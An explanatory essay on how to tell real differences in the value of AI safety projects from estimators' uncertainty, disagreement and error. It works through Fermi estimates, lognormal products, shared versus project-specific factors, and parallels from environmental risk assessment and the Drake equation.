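# Expert Disagreement and True Differences in the Value of AI Safety Work

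## What kinds of spread are being confused?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Money and skilled people are limited, so those who fund or do the work must choose among projects that have little in common. A project here means anything they could back, such as a single grant, an organisation, a training programme or a whole research agenda, which is a line of research with its own theory of how it reduces harm. Interpretability researchers, for example, study what happens inside a neural network, on the theory that people who understand how a system works can catch a dangerous one in time.

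Nobody can run a trial to count the catastrophes a grant prevented, so people who want a number tend to make a Fermi estimate, a rough figure found by multiplying several guesses. One might multiply the chance of an AI catastrophe (say 10%), the share of that chance a research agenda would remove if it succeeded (2%), the chance that it succeeds (10%) and the share of the success that one grant would buy (1%), which gives a cut in risk of two in a million. Errors in the guesses multiply too, and estimates for different projects often differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

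When estimates of projects' value range from 1 to 1,000, people often conclude that the best work must be worth hundreds of times more than typical work, and that finding it matters more than almost anything else a funder does.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gathered measured results from health, education and other fields for the charity's *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* He then had to guess about work that trials usually leave out, such as research funding and lobbying. Most AI safety work also falls into this group. Todd thought that including such work might widen the spread by a further factor of 2 to 10. He based this mostly on his impression of existing cost-effectiveness estimates, and he added that no actual data could support it and that the true figure might be much larger or smaller.

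People usually have in mind the lognormal distribution, which forms a bell curve when plotted on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. On that scale, a value ten times the median is as likely as a value one tenth of it. This shape arises when many independent factors multiply. A wide lognormal has a heavy tail, so a few extreme cases hold a large share of the total, and the average is far above the median. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) gives the example of a risk whose best estimate is 1 in 100,000 but could be off by a factor of 100 either way. The average risk is then about 1 in 2,000.

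A lognormal curve can describe either real differences among a hundred projects or one person's doubt about a single project, and nobody can tell which from the shape alone.

### Four spreads in one table

Real exercises produce a grid of estimates by rater and project. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative values of nine large grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field. Sempere thought the procedures might suit quick evaluations or help locate disagreements, but for important decisions he recommended slower methods, such as explicitly modelling each grant's path to impact.

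The invented grid below is smaller, with three raters and four projects. It also includes each project's true value per million dollars, in arbitrary units, which no real exercise can include. Each rater gives a central estimate and, in brackets, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Project | True value | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 (0.1–10) | 10 (1–100) | 4 (0.4–40) |
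| B | 4 | 20 (2–200) | 1 (0.1–10) | 8 (0.8–80) |
| C | 5 | 1 (0.1–10) | 30 (3–300) | 5 (0.5–50) |
| D | 10 | 40 (4–400) | 60 (6–600) | 6 (0.6–60) |

True dispersion is how much projects really differ in value per unit of cost. In the true-value column, it is the range from 2 to 10, a factor of five.

Subjective uncertainty is the width of one person's probability distribution for the value of one project, so it appears within a single cell of the table. Rater 1 thinks project A is worth about 1 but would not be surprised by 0.1 or 10. Every range in the table spans a factor of 100.

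Forecaster disagreement is how much different people's central estimates for the same project differ, which is the spread across a row. For project C, the estimates are 1, 30 and 5, so the highest is 30 times the lowest.

Estimation error is the gap between an estimate of a project's value and its true value. Todd describes measured impact as true impact plus noise. With Fermi estimates it is more natural to let the noise multiply:

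estimate = true value × error factor

Rater 2's figure for project C is then 30, which is the true value of 5 multiplied by an error factor of six. Rater 3 happens to be exactly right about the same project, despite having a range as wide as everyone else's. A person can be unsure or wrong without being both.

Suppose an outsider sees the raters' columns but not the true values. Rater 2's central estimates make the best project look 60 times as valuable as the worst, while Rater 3's make it look twice as valuable. The correct ratio is five. If the outsider pools all the ranges, the numbers run from 0.1 to 600, a ratio of 6,000, which is far larger than the true difference between any two projects in the table.

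If true dispersion were the only spread, every rater would write 2, 4, 5 and 10, with no range around any of them. We could then read the differences between projects directly from the estimates.

If only subjective uncertainty remained, all four projects would be worth the same, say 5, and all three raters would give each project a 5 with a range from 0.5 to 50, making all twelve cells identical. Each rater's belief would still span a factor of 100, but a funder could pick a project at random and lose nothing.

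Estimation error on its own is harder to detect. Suppose every project is again worth 5, but the raters are all certain of the same wrong estimates of 1, 20, 1 and 40. Without the true-value column, this grid looks exactly like one in which the projects really differ by a factor of 40. Agreement among the raters doesn't rule out this error, since people who read the same papers and talk to one another can easily share a mistake.

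When forecasters give different estimates of the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement always comes with some error. The closest example to disagreement alone has four projects, each worth 5, and three raters who are certain of their estimates. Rater 1 values every project at 1, Rater 2 at 5 and Rater 3 at 25. The highest and lowest estimates for each project differ by a factor of 25, yet each rater thinks that all the projects are equally good. If one rater counts only benefits to people now alive and another also counts future generations, they are estimating different quantities, and both may be right.

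### Value in advance and value in hindsight

A project's "true value" can mean its value in advance, which is its expected value before anyone knows the outcome, or its value in hindsight, which is what it turned out to be worth. Todd illustrates the difference with a lottery in which a thousand people buy tickets and one wins. Before the draw, every ticket has the same chance of winning, so there is no spread in expected value. Afterwards, one ticket is worth a fortune and the other 999 are worth nothing, so the spread of payoffs is as extreme as it could be.

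The arithmetic is simple if the prize is $1,000. Each ticket is worth $1 in advance. In hindsight the top 0.1% of tickets hold all of the value, which is a heavier tail than anyone proposes for AI safety. In general,

variance in hindsight = variance of the values in advance + average variance due to luck

and for the lottery, in squared dollars, this reads 999 = 0 + 999. Luck supplies everything. In a different lottery, where some people held tickets with better odds, the first term on the right would be above zero, but nobody could work out how far above from a list of the winnings.

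Todd suspects that something like this affects the measured results for social programmes. Many may have looked about equally promising beforehand, and a few turned out well. He makes the same point about smallpox eradication, which the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated has saved lives at about $25 each. Eradication could have failed, so its expected cost-effectiveness when governments were deciding whether to fund it was lower than this estimate suggests.

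A funder can act only on value in advance, so the table above uses true values of that kind. Using value in advance also determines what counts as an error. A rater who values every lottery ticket at $1 has made no mistake about value in advance, even though one ticket turns out to be worth $1,000 after the draw. Similarly, suppose a funder supports fifty young researchers with similar records, and one of them finds the technique that everybody later uses. In hindsight, that grant was worth far more than the other forty-nine together. That does not show that anyone could have picked it out, or that the fifty grants differed in value when the funder made them.

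### The same confusion in environmental risk assessment

People who assess the risks of pollution ran into a version of this problem decades ago. They use the word "variability" for real differences between people, places or times, and "uncertainty" for a lack of knowledge. The two are easy to mix up. *Aggregation*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1994 report on risk assessment, observes that they share terms such as "standard deviation" and "upper confidence limit" although they are quite different, and it recommends keeping them apart. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the recommendation, and its *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) repeats it, while noting that some authors treat variability as one kind of uncertainty.

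The handbook explains the difference with lead in drinking water. Some people drink much more water than others, and this spread is called variability. An assessor can describe it by measuring how much a sample of the population drinks, and may be able to do the same for the concentration of lead in the water. The assessor also needs to know how much of the lead a person swallows ends up in the blood. A risk model may represent this absorption by a single constant, and scientists may not know its value well, which is called uncertainty. If the constant is ten times larger than the assessor supposed, the model's estimate of everyone's absorbed lead rises tenfold, but someone who drinks three litres a day still takes in three times as much as someone who drinks one litre of the same water.

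The EPA's practical test is whether better information would shrink the spread. Its current guidance page, *Uncertainty and Variability*, uses the example of body weight. Weighing each person gives a better picture of the population than judging by eye, but it doesn't change how much people's weights differ. The test works well on the invented table. If the three raters had perfect information, their ranges would narrow to single values and their disagreements and errors would disappear, but the factor of five between project A and project D would remain.

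Either kind of spread can occur with almost none of the other. The National Academies describe how a US safety commission in the 1980s had to decide how close together manufacturers should set the slats of a baby's crib. There was presumably almost no uncertainty about the average size of an infant's head, but infants' heads differ, so the commission still had to choose which infants to design for. The absorption constant is the opposite case, because it is a single number that people know poorly.

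People can also mistake real variation for measurement error, or the reverse. The distance to the moon varies between about 221,000 and 253,000 miles because the orbit is an ellipse, but the National Research Council imagines astronomers who have only a few scattered measurements and conclude that their instruments are at fault. The inference about AI safety projects risks the opposite mistake of treating error as real variation. The EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), a guide to simulating risks by repeated random sampling, warns that standard data analysis tends to overstate variability because it includes measurement error without separating it out. To guard against this, medical statisticians combining trials speak of heterogeneity only where observed effects differ by more than chance alone would produce, as *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup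 interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) explains.

When an assessor merges variability and uncertainty, the National Academies point out, the resulting distribution describes the risk to one person drawn at random from the population, but regulators usually care about the people most exposed or most sensitive. Two case studies attached to the 1994 report merged the two, one of them an analysis of a coal-fired power plant. The National Research Council concluded that their "uncertainty" distributions could not properly describe the uncertainty in the number of people harmed, or in the risk to any particular person. The pooled range of 0.1 to 600 in the invented table has the same defect. It describes what a randomly chosen rater might believe about a randomly chosen project, which is little use to a funder deciding between B and D.

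The parallel is limited because an assessor can measure how much water people drink, and so observe the variability more or less directly, but no one can sample the true values of AI safety projects this way. Any estimate of how much those values vary that is based on ratings will be affected by the raters' errors.

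## Why do rough estimates of AI safety work span several orders of magnitude?

Real estimates of AI safety work often have even wider ranges than those in the invented table. Much of the width comes from multiplying the guesses in a Fermi estimate, because modest uncertainty about each guess combines into large uncertainty about the product.

### How doubts multiply

Suppose a project's value V is the product of n factors:

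V = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log V = log F₁ + log F₂ + … + log Fₙ

The logarithm here is the power of ten that gives a number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. If the factors are independent, meaning that learning one would tell you nothing about the others, then the variances of their logarithms add as well:

variance of log V = variance of log F₁ + … + variance of log Fₙ

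Under the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, as long as no single one dominates. If log V is such a sum, it is approximately normal, and V is approximately lognormal. The book chapter *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs* illustrates this with body weight. Someone who gains 20% one year and 30% the next ends up at 120% × 130% = 156% of their starting weight. When the chapter's simulation applies forty random yearly gains to each person, the final weights are approximately lognormal.

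Suppose an estimate of the value of AI safety work is the product of five independent lognormal factors, and the estimator gives each a median of 10% and a 90% range from 3.2% to 32%. Each factor then has a tenfold range, which is 1 unit wide on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The variances of independent factors add on that scale, so the product's 90% range is √5, or about 2.24, units wide. This is a range of about 170-fold, since 10 to the power √5 is about 170.

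The high end of the estimator's range is 10 times the low end for each factor and about 170 times the low end for the product. The product's median is 1 in 100,000, and its range runs from about 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 7,600.

An estimator who multiplies all the low ends, then all the high ends, instead gets a high estimate 100,000 times the low one. That range would be right only if the factors were perfectly correlated, so that if one was too low, all of them were too low by the same proportion. If the factors are independent, some errors usually cancel.

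The wider a lognormal distribution is, the further its average rises above its median:

mean ÷ median = exp(s²/2)

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. In the example s is 1.57, so the mean is 3.4 times the median. The true value would fall below the mean 78% of the time.

| Factors, each with a 90% range spanning a factor of 10 | 90% range of the product spans a factor of | Mean ÷ median |
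|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 1.3 |
| Five, independent | 170 | 3.4 |
| Ten, independent | 1,450 | 12 |
| Five, correlation of 0.5 between each pair of logarithms | 7,500 | 39 |
| Five, perfectly correlated | 100,000 | 460 |

A funder who wants to maximise expected value needs the mean, and multiplying best guesses may not give it. If the five best guesses are medians, their product is the median of the result, and the mean in this example is 3.4 times higher. If they are means, their product is the correct mean when the factors are independent, but it is too low when they are positively correlated.

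The factor with the widest range matters far more than the rest, because the width of the product's range, in orders of magnitude, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the factors' widths. If one factor's range is 1,000-fold and four others are 10-fold each, the product's range is about 4,000-fold. Learning the four narrower factors exactly would still leave a 1,000-fold range, while learning only the widest would reduce it to 100-fold.

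### Point estimates in a long product

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises. People usually enter a single number for each factor. The answers often suggest that the galaxy should be full of civilisations, so it seems puzzling that we see no sign of any, a problem known as the Fermi paradox.

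Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that the paradox comes from treating guesses as certain. In its toy example, nine factors multiply to give the probability of intelligent life arising at a star, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for each factor gives a probability of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If that probability were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time.

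The average number of civilisations is 100 either way, because each factor has a mean of 0.1. The median is only about 9, because a few small factors can make the whole product tiny. In this example, the point estimates would work just as well for a funder who cares only about expected value, but they would badly mislead one who wants to know how likely a grant is to achieve almost nothing.

Sandberg and colleagues then used ranges based on what scientists know about the real factors. Their range for the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation, for example, ran from 100 years to 10 billion years. They were least sure how often life begins, and gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, and the median was 0.32. They estimated a 52% probability that the expected number is below one.

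They also tried a method that relied less on their own judgement, mixing and matching values for each factor from dozens of published estimates. This gave a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a 30% chance of a number below one.

The figures 27 million and 0.32 both summarise beliefs about the same galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues call their conclusion "a statement about our state of knowledge" rather than a new measurement. The spread reflects subjective uncertainty, like the range in a single cell of the invented table.

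### The Centre for the Governance of AI, factor by factor

Sempere cited the Fermi paradox paper in a 2022 AI safety example, alongside his comparison of grants by several researchers. He estimated how much the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy, reduces existential risk. GovAI hopes to help partly by having people in positions where they can put safety strategies into practice. Sempere thought it a promising sign that Allan Dafoe of GovAI had become head of long-term strategy and governance at the AI company DeepMind.

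He first gave each step a single number, then replaced the numbers with 90% ranges. The last column below is calculated from his ranges and shows how much each factor contributes to the variance of the logarithm. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

| Factor | Point value | 90% range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 33% |
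| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 7% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% | 0.1% |
| GovAI's increase in the chance that it goes well | 5 percentage points (from 50% to 55%) | 0.1 to 10 percentage points | 60% |

The point values multiply to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, a cut in risk of 0.162 percentage points. Sempere's published figure is half that, 0.081 percentage points. Multiplying by the 50% starting chance as well gives the published figure, but that step isn't needed because a rise from 50% to 55% is already a gain of 5 percentage points.

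His published result is 0.52 percentage points, but the four ranges as printed give a mean of about 0.052. The tenfold difference suggests a misplaced decimal point. The printed ranges also give a median of about 0.011 and a 90% interval from roughly 0.00056 to 0.21, a factor of about 380.

Sempere concluded that replacing point estimates with ranges had raised the overall estimate about sixfold, but with the corrected figures, it fell to about a third of the point estimate. The main reason is that, according to a comment in his code, he changed his mind about the last factor while writing down its range. The lognormal range he used, from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, has a median of 1 and a mean of about 2.6, both well below his original guess of 5.

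That last factor also accounts for most of the interval's width. If Sempere had known it exactly, the interval would have spanned a factor of about 43 instead of 380. Knowing exactly where AGI will arise and which company will build it would have narrowed the interval only to a factor of about 300. Sempere based the 5-point guess mostly on Dafoe's job, called the method very crude, and could imagine a better estimate falling anywhere from below 0.5 to above 5.

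The correction doesn't overturn Sempere's conclusion that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity. He used someone else's suggestion that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. At that price, the corrected mean is worth about $0.5 billion to $5 billion. Sempere noted that GovAI's budget was far below his published valuation, which was much higher than the corrected one. At the bottom of the 90% interval, though, GovAI's work would be worth only about $6 million to $56 million.

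### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

There are still few public estimates of this sort. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness figures for AI safety charities, as the evaluator GiveWell does for global health. Michael Dickens, who writes about cost-effectiveness, replied that anyone making such an estimate would have to make up numbers for highly uncertain inputs, and that changing those numbers would radically change the results. He still thought people should try to make these estimates more often.

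A week later, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which gave estimates for video channels. They multiplied views, video length and the share of each video that people watch, then adjusted for the quality of the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how much they agreed with that message. They divided the result by cost to get "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar.

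Trazzi makes such videos himself, and his short ones scored 18. He replied with his own viewing data, which raised the total viewing time about sevenfold, and argued that the cost should be $8,000 instead of $24,000. Together these changes raised the score to 389. Abramovitch was willing to accept corrections to the data but thought that unpaid time should count, which would make the cost $26,000 and the score about 120. Trazzi also put the combined quality adjustment at about 1.0, compared with Abramovitch and Austin's 0.1, which would multiply any of these scores by ten. These videos were among the easiest AI safety work to measure, and the estimate does not cover how much a minute of viewing reduces the risk of catastrophe.

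An estimate that goes all the way to lives saved needs many more guesses. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to work out the value of a short career in safety research for a student graduating in 2029. The main inputs were:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Proportional cut in that risk for each doubling of research effort | 5% |
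| The student's contribution to the field | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through a top global health charity | $4,000 |

Hazem estimated that the career would do as much good as donating $13.6 million to such charities. The inputs give nearly the same figure if the field's total research effort doubles about three times.

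The inputs vary greatly in quality. The cost of saving a life is based on GiveWell's research, but Hazem says that nobody has measured the 5% and calls the 30% a judgement call. Hazem mistakenly attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, and a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The result is proportional to this input, so the correction alone would raise the estimated value of the career to about $450 million. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other numbers in it may also be wrong.

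Estimators can avoid multiplying many factors together by asking a narrower question. For *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), the company FutureSearch used its AI forecaster to assess 18 AI safety proposals, choosing one observable outcome for each. For the campaign group ControlAI, the outcome was having 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US listed on its campaign statements. The forecast probability was 39% with no donation and 70% with $1 million. Across the 18 proposals, full funding raised the forecast probability by between 3 and 31 percentage points, a spread of only about a factor of ten. These forecasts don't measure how much the outcomes are worth, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in a full estimate.

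Another way to avoid the multiplication is to guess the final answer. ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* puts the chance of banning artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 30% for $500 million a year. According to a footnote, the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". A single guess like this can look more precise than a product of six factors, but only because it doesn't show the uncertainty in the intermediate steps.

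### When a product is not lognormal

Multiplying a few factors doesn't always produce a lognormal distribution, though people sometimes assume it must. The result depends on the shape of each factor's distribution. Five normally distributed factors were enough in *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs*, where their product closely matched the speeds of 1,592 runners in a 10-kilometre race. The Drake equation has seven factors, but its result wasn't lognormal. The factor for the origin of life had two separate peaks, one where life nearly always arises and one where it almost never does, and it was so uncertain that the final distribution had two peaks as well.

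Lognormal distributions also have no upper limit, so they can include probabilities above 100%. Sempere's range of 80% to 100% for DeepMind would put a 5% chance on a probability above 100%, so his code cuts off everything above that point. He noted that he should have used a distribution designed for probabilities. For GovAI, the cutoff lowers the mean only slightly, from 0.056 to 0.052 percentage points. The 100% limit matters more when an estimate includes several fairly likely steps, because a guess of 50% can be too low by a factor of two at most but too high by a factor of a thousand.

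Correlated errors are harder to deal with. Sempere made each step conditional on the one before, so his estimate allows for dependence between the events, but his errors could still be correlated. Someone who is too optimistic about GovAI's influence may be too optimistic about other steps for the same reason. As the table of ranges showed, even a moderate correlation makes the final range much wider.

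Some multiplicative processes produce a power law instead of a lognormal distribution. In a power law, each tenfold increase in value is rarer by the same factor, whereas in a lognormal that factor keeps growing, so extreme values eventually become much rarer. A power law can arise when random growth repeatedly multiplies a quantity that cannot fall below a minimum. It can also arise when the number of multiplications varies at random, as it might among organisations of different ages.

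Even a true lognormal distribution may have a tail too small to matter. In the five-factor example, the best 1% of possibilities account for 22% of the expected value. If the 90% range spanned a factor of only 1.4, they would account for 1.3%, and the distribution would look almost normal.

The lognormal model also requires every value to be above zero, since zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, but safety work can fail completely or do harm. Dickens objected to Hazem's model on these grounds, arguing that much past safety research had made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. Another commenter pointed to a model from the research group Rethink Priorities. Its default settings for a small AI safety project give a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good, which means about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. The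 median value of such a project is zero, and whether its mean is positive depends on how large the benefits and harms would be.

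## Does a wide belief about one project imply a wide spread across projects?

People use the fact that the factors in a project's value multiply to support two different claims about AI safety work. The first is that a few projects are worth far more than the rest, because projects differ in many ways, such as the skill of the team and the cost of the work, and these differences multiply. The second is that anyone's belief about the value of a single project covers several orders of magnitude, because nobody knows the size of most of the factors.

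The algebra is the same, and either argument can end in a lognormal distribution. But neither claim implies the other, because a factor can be unknown without differing between projects, and it can differ between projects without being unknown:

| | Same for every project | Differs between projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The number of people alive today | How much each project costs |
| **Unknown** | The chance of an AI catastrophe | Whether a project's method will work |

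Factors in the right-hand column create true dispersion, and factors in the bottom row create subjective uncertainty. Anyone who infers a wide spread across projects from a wide belief about one project is assuming that most of the unknown factors differ between projects, as in the bottom right-hand cell.

### From one bednet estimate to every intervention

Jeff Kaufman's 2015 blog post about charity, *Effectiveness*, moves from one claim to the other in a few sentences. It responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that charities differ as much as effective altruists often claim. Hanson had compared two conference talks. In one, William MacAskill suggested that the effectiveness of charitable interventions follows a thick-tailed power law. In the other, Eva Vivalt presented data in which estimated effects looked close to normally distributed.

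Kaufman replied that the two speakers were describing different quantities. Vivalt's data gave effect sizes in standard deviations, for pairs such as bednets and malaria or improved stoves and chest pain, and excluded cost. He argued that even if all those effects are normally distributed, benefit per dollar can be lognormal, because it usually depends on a series of causal steps whose effects multiply. His example was GiveWell's estimate for distributing bednets. Such an estimate, when fully broken down, multiplies many steps, so he thought it made sense that "we'd see a log-normal distribution of bottom-line effectiveness".

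GiveWell's spreadsheet covers only bednets, though. Its many steps are a reason to think that GiveWell could be far wrong about bednets, but they don't show that bednets differ in value from deworming pills or cash transfers. That depends on whether the numbers in the corresponding steps differ between interventions. If every charity's spreadsheet multiplied the same forty unknown numbers, every result would be very uncertain, but all of them would be equal.

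Kaufman's conclusion would follow if he added the premise that delivery costs, the number of people who are ill and the share of them who benefit vary more or less independently from one health programme to another. These factors surely do vary, but the premise has to be supported by evidence from comparing interventions.

Kaufman had some evidence of this kind from the Disease Control Priorities Project, which compares the cost-effectiveness of health interventions. He plotted its estimates, and a lognormal curve fitted them much better than a normal one. The base-10 logarithms of the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.93. At face value, this means that the middle 90% of interventions span a factor of about 1,100, and that half of all pairs differ by less than a factor of about eight. He warned that the underlying numbers "aren't very good" and that reasoning about what shape to expect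 is not very reliable. Errors in the estimates also probably make the spread look wider than it is.

AI safety has no such table of measured results, so anyone who applies Kaufman's reasoning there can rely only on the number of multiplied steps, which is the weaker part of his argument.

### Shared and specific factors

One envelope holds 20 foreign banknotes and another holds 40, all of the same currency and denomination. Someone who has no idea of the exchange rate can't say what either envelope is worth to within a factor of a thousand, but knows that the second is worth exactly twice as much as the first.

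The same thing can happen with projects. On a logarithmic scale, the value of project j per unit of cost is the sum of two parts:

log₁₀ Vⱼ = C + Sⱼ

C combines the factors that multiply the value of every project equally, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe. Sⱼ combines the factors specific to project j. Suppose C and Sⱼ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.3. One standard deviation is then a factor of ten for C and a factor of two for Sⱼ.

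Someone who knows only these figures has a very wide belief about any one project. The variances add to 1.0² + 0.3² = 1.09, so the standard deviation is 1.04. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so it spans 3.43 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,700.

Comparing two projects means dividing one value by the other:

Vⱼ ÷ Vₖ = 10^(C + Sⱼ) ÷ 10^(C + Sₖ) = 10^(Sⱼ − Sₖ)

C cancels regardless of its value or how uncertain it is. The difference Sⱼ − Sₖ has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. In a typical pair, the better project is worth 1.9 times as much as the other. The gap exceeds a factor of 10 in about 2% of pairs and a factor of 100 in about two pairs in a million.

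Given the true spread between projects, learning the exact value of ten projects and backing the best would do only about 2.5 times as much good, on average, as picking one at random. A funder who mistook the factor of 2,700 for that spread would expect a typical pair of projects to differ by a factor of ten, and more than one pair in six to differ by over 100, so they would spend heavily on finding the best project.

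In Hazem's estimate of the value of a career in safety research, four of the six main inputs are the same for every student who joins the field. Only the student's own contribution, and the share of it that nobody else would have made, are specific to the student. Correcting the chance of catastrophe made the career 33 times as valuable, but the same correction would also multiply the value of every other student's safety career by 33.

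A shared factor cancels only when comparing projects that share it. The correction still matters to a student choosing between safety research and donating to health charities, because the value of the donations doesn't depend on that factor. It matters for the same reason to a funder deciding how much to spend on AI safety in total.

In *Variability and Uncertainty Meet Risk Management and Risk Communication*, risk analyst Kimberly Thompson discusses the risk of being killed on the ground by a crashing aeroplane. A 1992 estimate put an average American's lifetime risk at 4.2 in a million. Thompson and colleagues later updated the data and got 0.9 in a million, and they found that the risk varies by a factor of about 100 with distance from an airport. As with the lead in drinking water, a change in the national crash rate would scale everyone's risk but wouldn't change that ratio, as long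 as planes crash in the same sorts of places. Thompson adds that a lifetime figure requires guessing how air travel will change over 70 years, an uncertainty that also applies to people at every distance.

Thompson quotes the National Research Council as saying that uncertainty forces officials to judge how likely they are to have overestimated or underestimated the risk for everyone, whereas variability makes it certain that some people's risks are above any chosen level and others' are below it. Similarly, a funder who is unsure about the chance of an AI catastrophe may be overvaluing the whole portfolio, and moving money between its grants won't correct that.

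### When the shared part does not cancel

Two projects can depend on the same unknown in opposite ways. Suppose one has value only if someone builds AGI before 2030, and the other only if nobody does. Sempere's 90% range for the chance of AGI before 2030 was 1% to 30%. At the low end, the second project is 99 times as likely to have value as the first, and at the high end only about 2.3 times as likely. The ratio between the two projects' values therefore changes by a factor of 42. C cancels only if each project's value is proportional to it.

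Other unknowns are common to some projects and not to others. Ten grants for interpretability all depend on whether people can learn enough from a network's internals to catch a dangerous system. If they can't, all ten may be worth little, while grants for AI policy are unaffected. A third term, one for each research agenda, can represent this:

log₁₀ V = C + A + S

If the standard deviations are 0.8 for C, 0.5 for A (the agenda's part) and 0.3 for S, the belief about one project spans a factor of about 1,800. Two projects typically differ by a factor of 1.9 if they are in the same agenda and 3.6 if they are in different ones. So beliefs about single projects could be wide while differences in value are fairly large between agendas and small within them.

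We therefore need evidence to tell how much of the uncertainty about AI safety projects is shared, and Sempere's estimate for GovAI shows that the part specific to one project can be large. Suppose another group also tries to influence DeepMind. The two groups would share his first three factors, about when and where AGI arises, which account for about 40% of the variance. The rest comes from how much GovAI improves the outcome. If the other group's influence is just as uncertain, and independent of GovAI's, the 90% range for the ratio of the two groups' values spans a factor of about 670, compared with 380 for GovAI's value alone.

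In general, we know the ratio of two projects' values better than either value only if the uncertainty they share has a larger variance than the uncertainty specific to each. Some of the doubt about GovAI's influence may be shared, though, because nobody knows how much any outside group can change what an AI company does.

### Guessing the shared factor twice

C cancels only if the person comparing two projects uses the same C for both. People who value projects one at a time often don't. The essay *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* describes Alice and Bob, who must choose between two ways of cutting carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much option X would cut emissions and multiplies that by her estimate of how much good each unit of reduction does. Bob does the same for option Y, using his own estimate of the good per unit. They choose the option with the higher product.

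Even if both estimates are unbiased, the method adds unnecessary noise. X is better if it cuts emissions more, regardless of how much good each unit of reduction does. Suppose X cuts emissions twice as much as Y, and Alice and Bob estimate the cuts without error. If each of their guesses about the good done per unit has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 6.6 of the truth, and their errors are independent, they will choose Y about a third of the time.

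Alice and Bob could fix this by comparing notes because the step they share is easy to spot, but the essay argues that this is rarely true of real estimates. Estimates for a health programme and a school programme may have no spreadsheet line in common, even though both depend on how a poor country's society will develop. Having one person make all the estimates doesn't help enough either, because people who estimate the same thing twice without remembering their first answer tend to get a different result. The essay suggests asking comparative questions instead, such as how many more people X reaches than Y, and how much more it helps each of them.

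Researchers who calculate the carbon footprints of products face the same problem. *Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts* (Henriksson, Heijungs and colleagues, 2015) compares catfish from 36 small family farms and 36 large corporate farms in Vietnam. The footprint of each type was very uncertain, but much of the uncertainty was common to both because the farms used many of the same supplies and services. In each of 1,000 simulated runs, the researchers drew one value for every shared unknown, used it for both types of farm, and subtracted one footprint from the other. The farms didn't share emissions from the fish ponds, so the researchers drew those separately for each type.

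The family farms' footprint was larger by a median of 824 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of fish. Henriksson and colleagues also report that the difference was highly significant (p < 0.001), but its size is more informative, since simulating more runs can make almost any difference significant. They list 15 earlier analyses that compared products. Eight of those treated the products' unknowns as independent, so mistakes about which unknowns are shared are common even among people who model uncertainty professionally.

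### Three cases

Each row below describes a different set of projects. The ranges are 90% intervals. Where the spread between projects or the uncertainty about them is large, its standard deviation is one order of magnitude.

| | Belief about one project spans a factor of | Typical ratio between two projects | Can a funder tell which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical projects of unknown value | 1,950 | 1 | Neither is better |
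| Well-understood projects that differ greatly | 2 | 9 | Usually |
| Projects with independent unknowns | 1,950 | 9 in hindsight | Not yet |

Suppose a training programme has a hundred places, all equally useful, but nobody knows how much good it does to train a safety researcher. A funder's belief about the value of each place spans a factor of 1,950. Learning the true value might persuade the funder to pay for all the places or none, but it would give the funder no reason to prefer one place to another.

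Projects can also differ greatly in value when the value of each is well understood. *Parameter uncertainty and variability in evaluative fate and exposure models* (Hertwich, McKone and Pease, 1999) estimated the doses that people could receive from emissions of 236 chemicals. The estimates spanned ten orders of magnitude. For a single chemical, uncertainty about its properties and variation in people's exposure and surroundings typically gave a range of only one to two orders of magnitude. The researchers grouped the chemicals by main route of exposure, such as eating fish, and simulated only one from each group.

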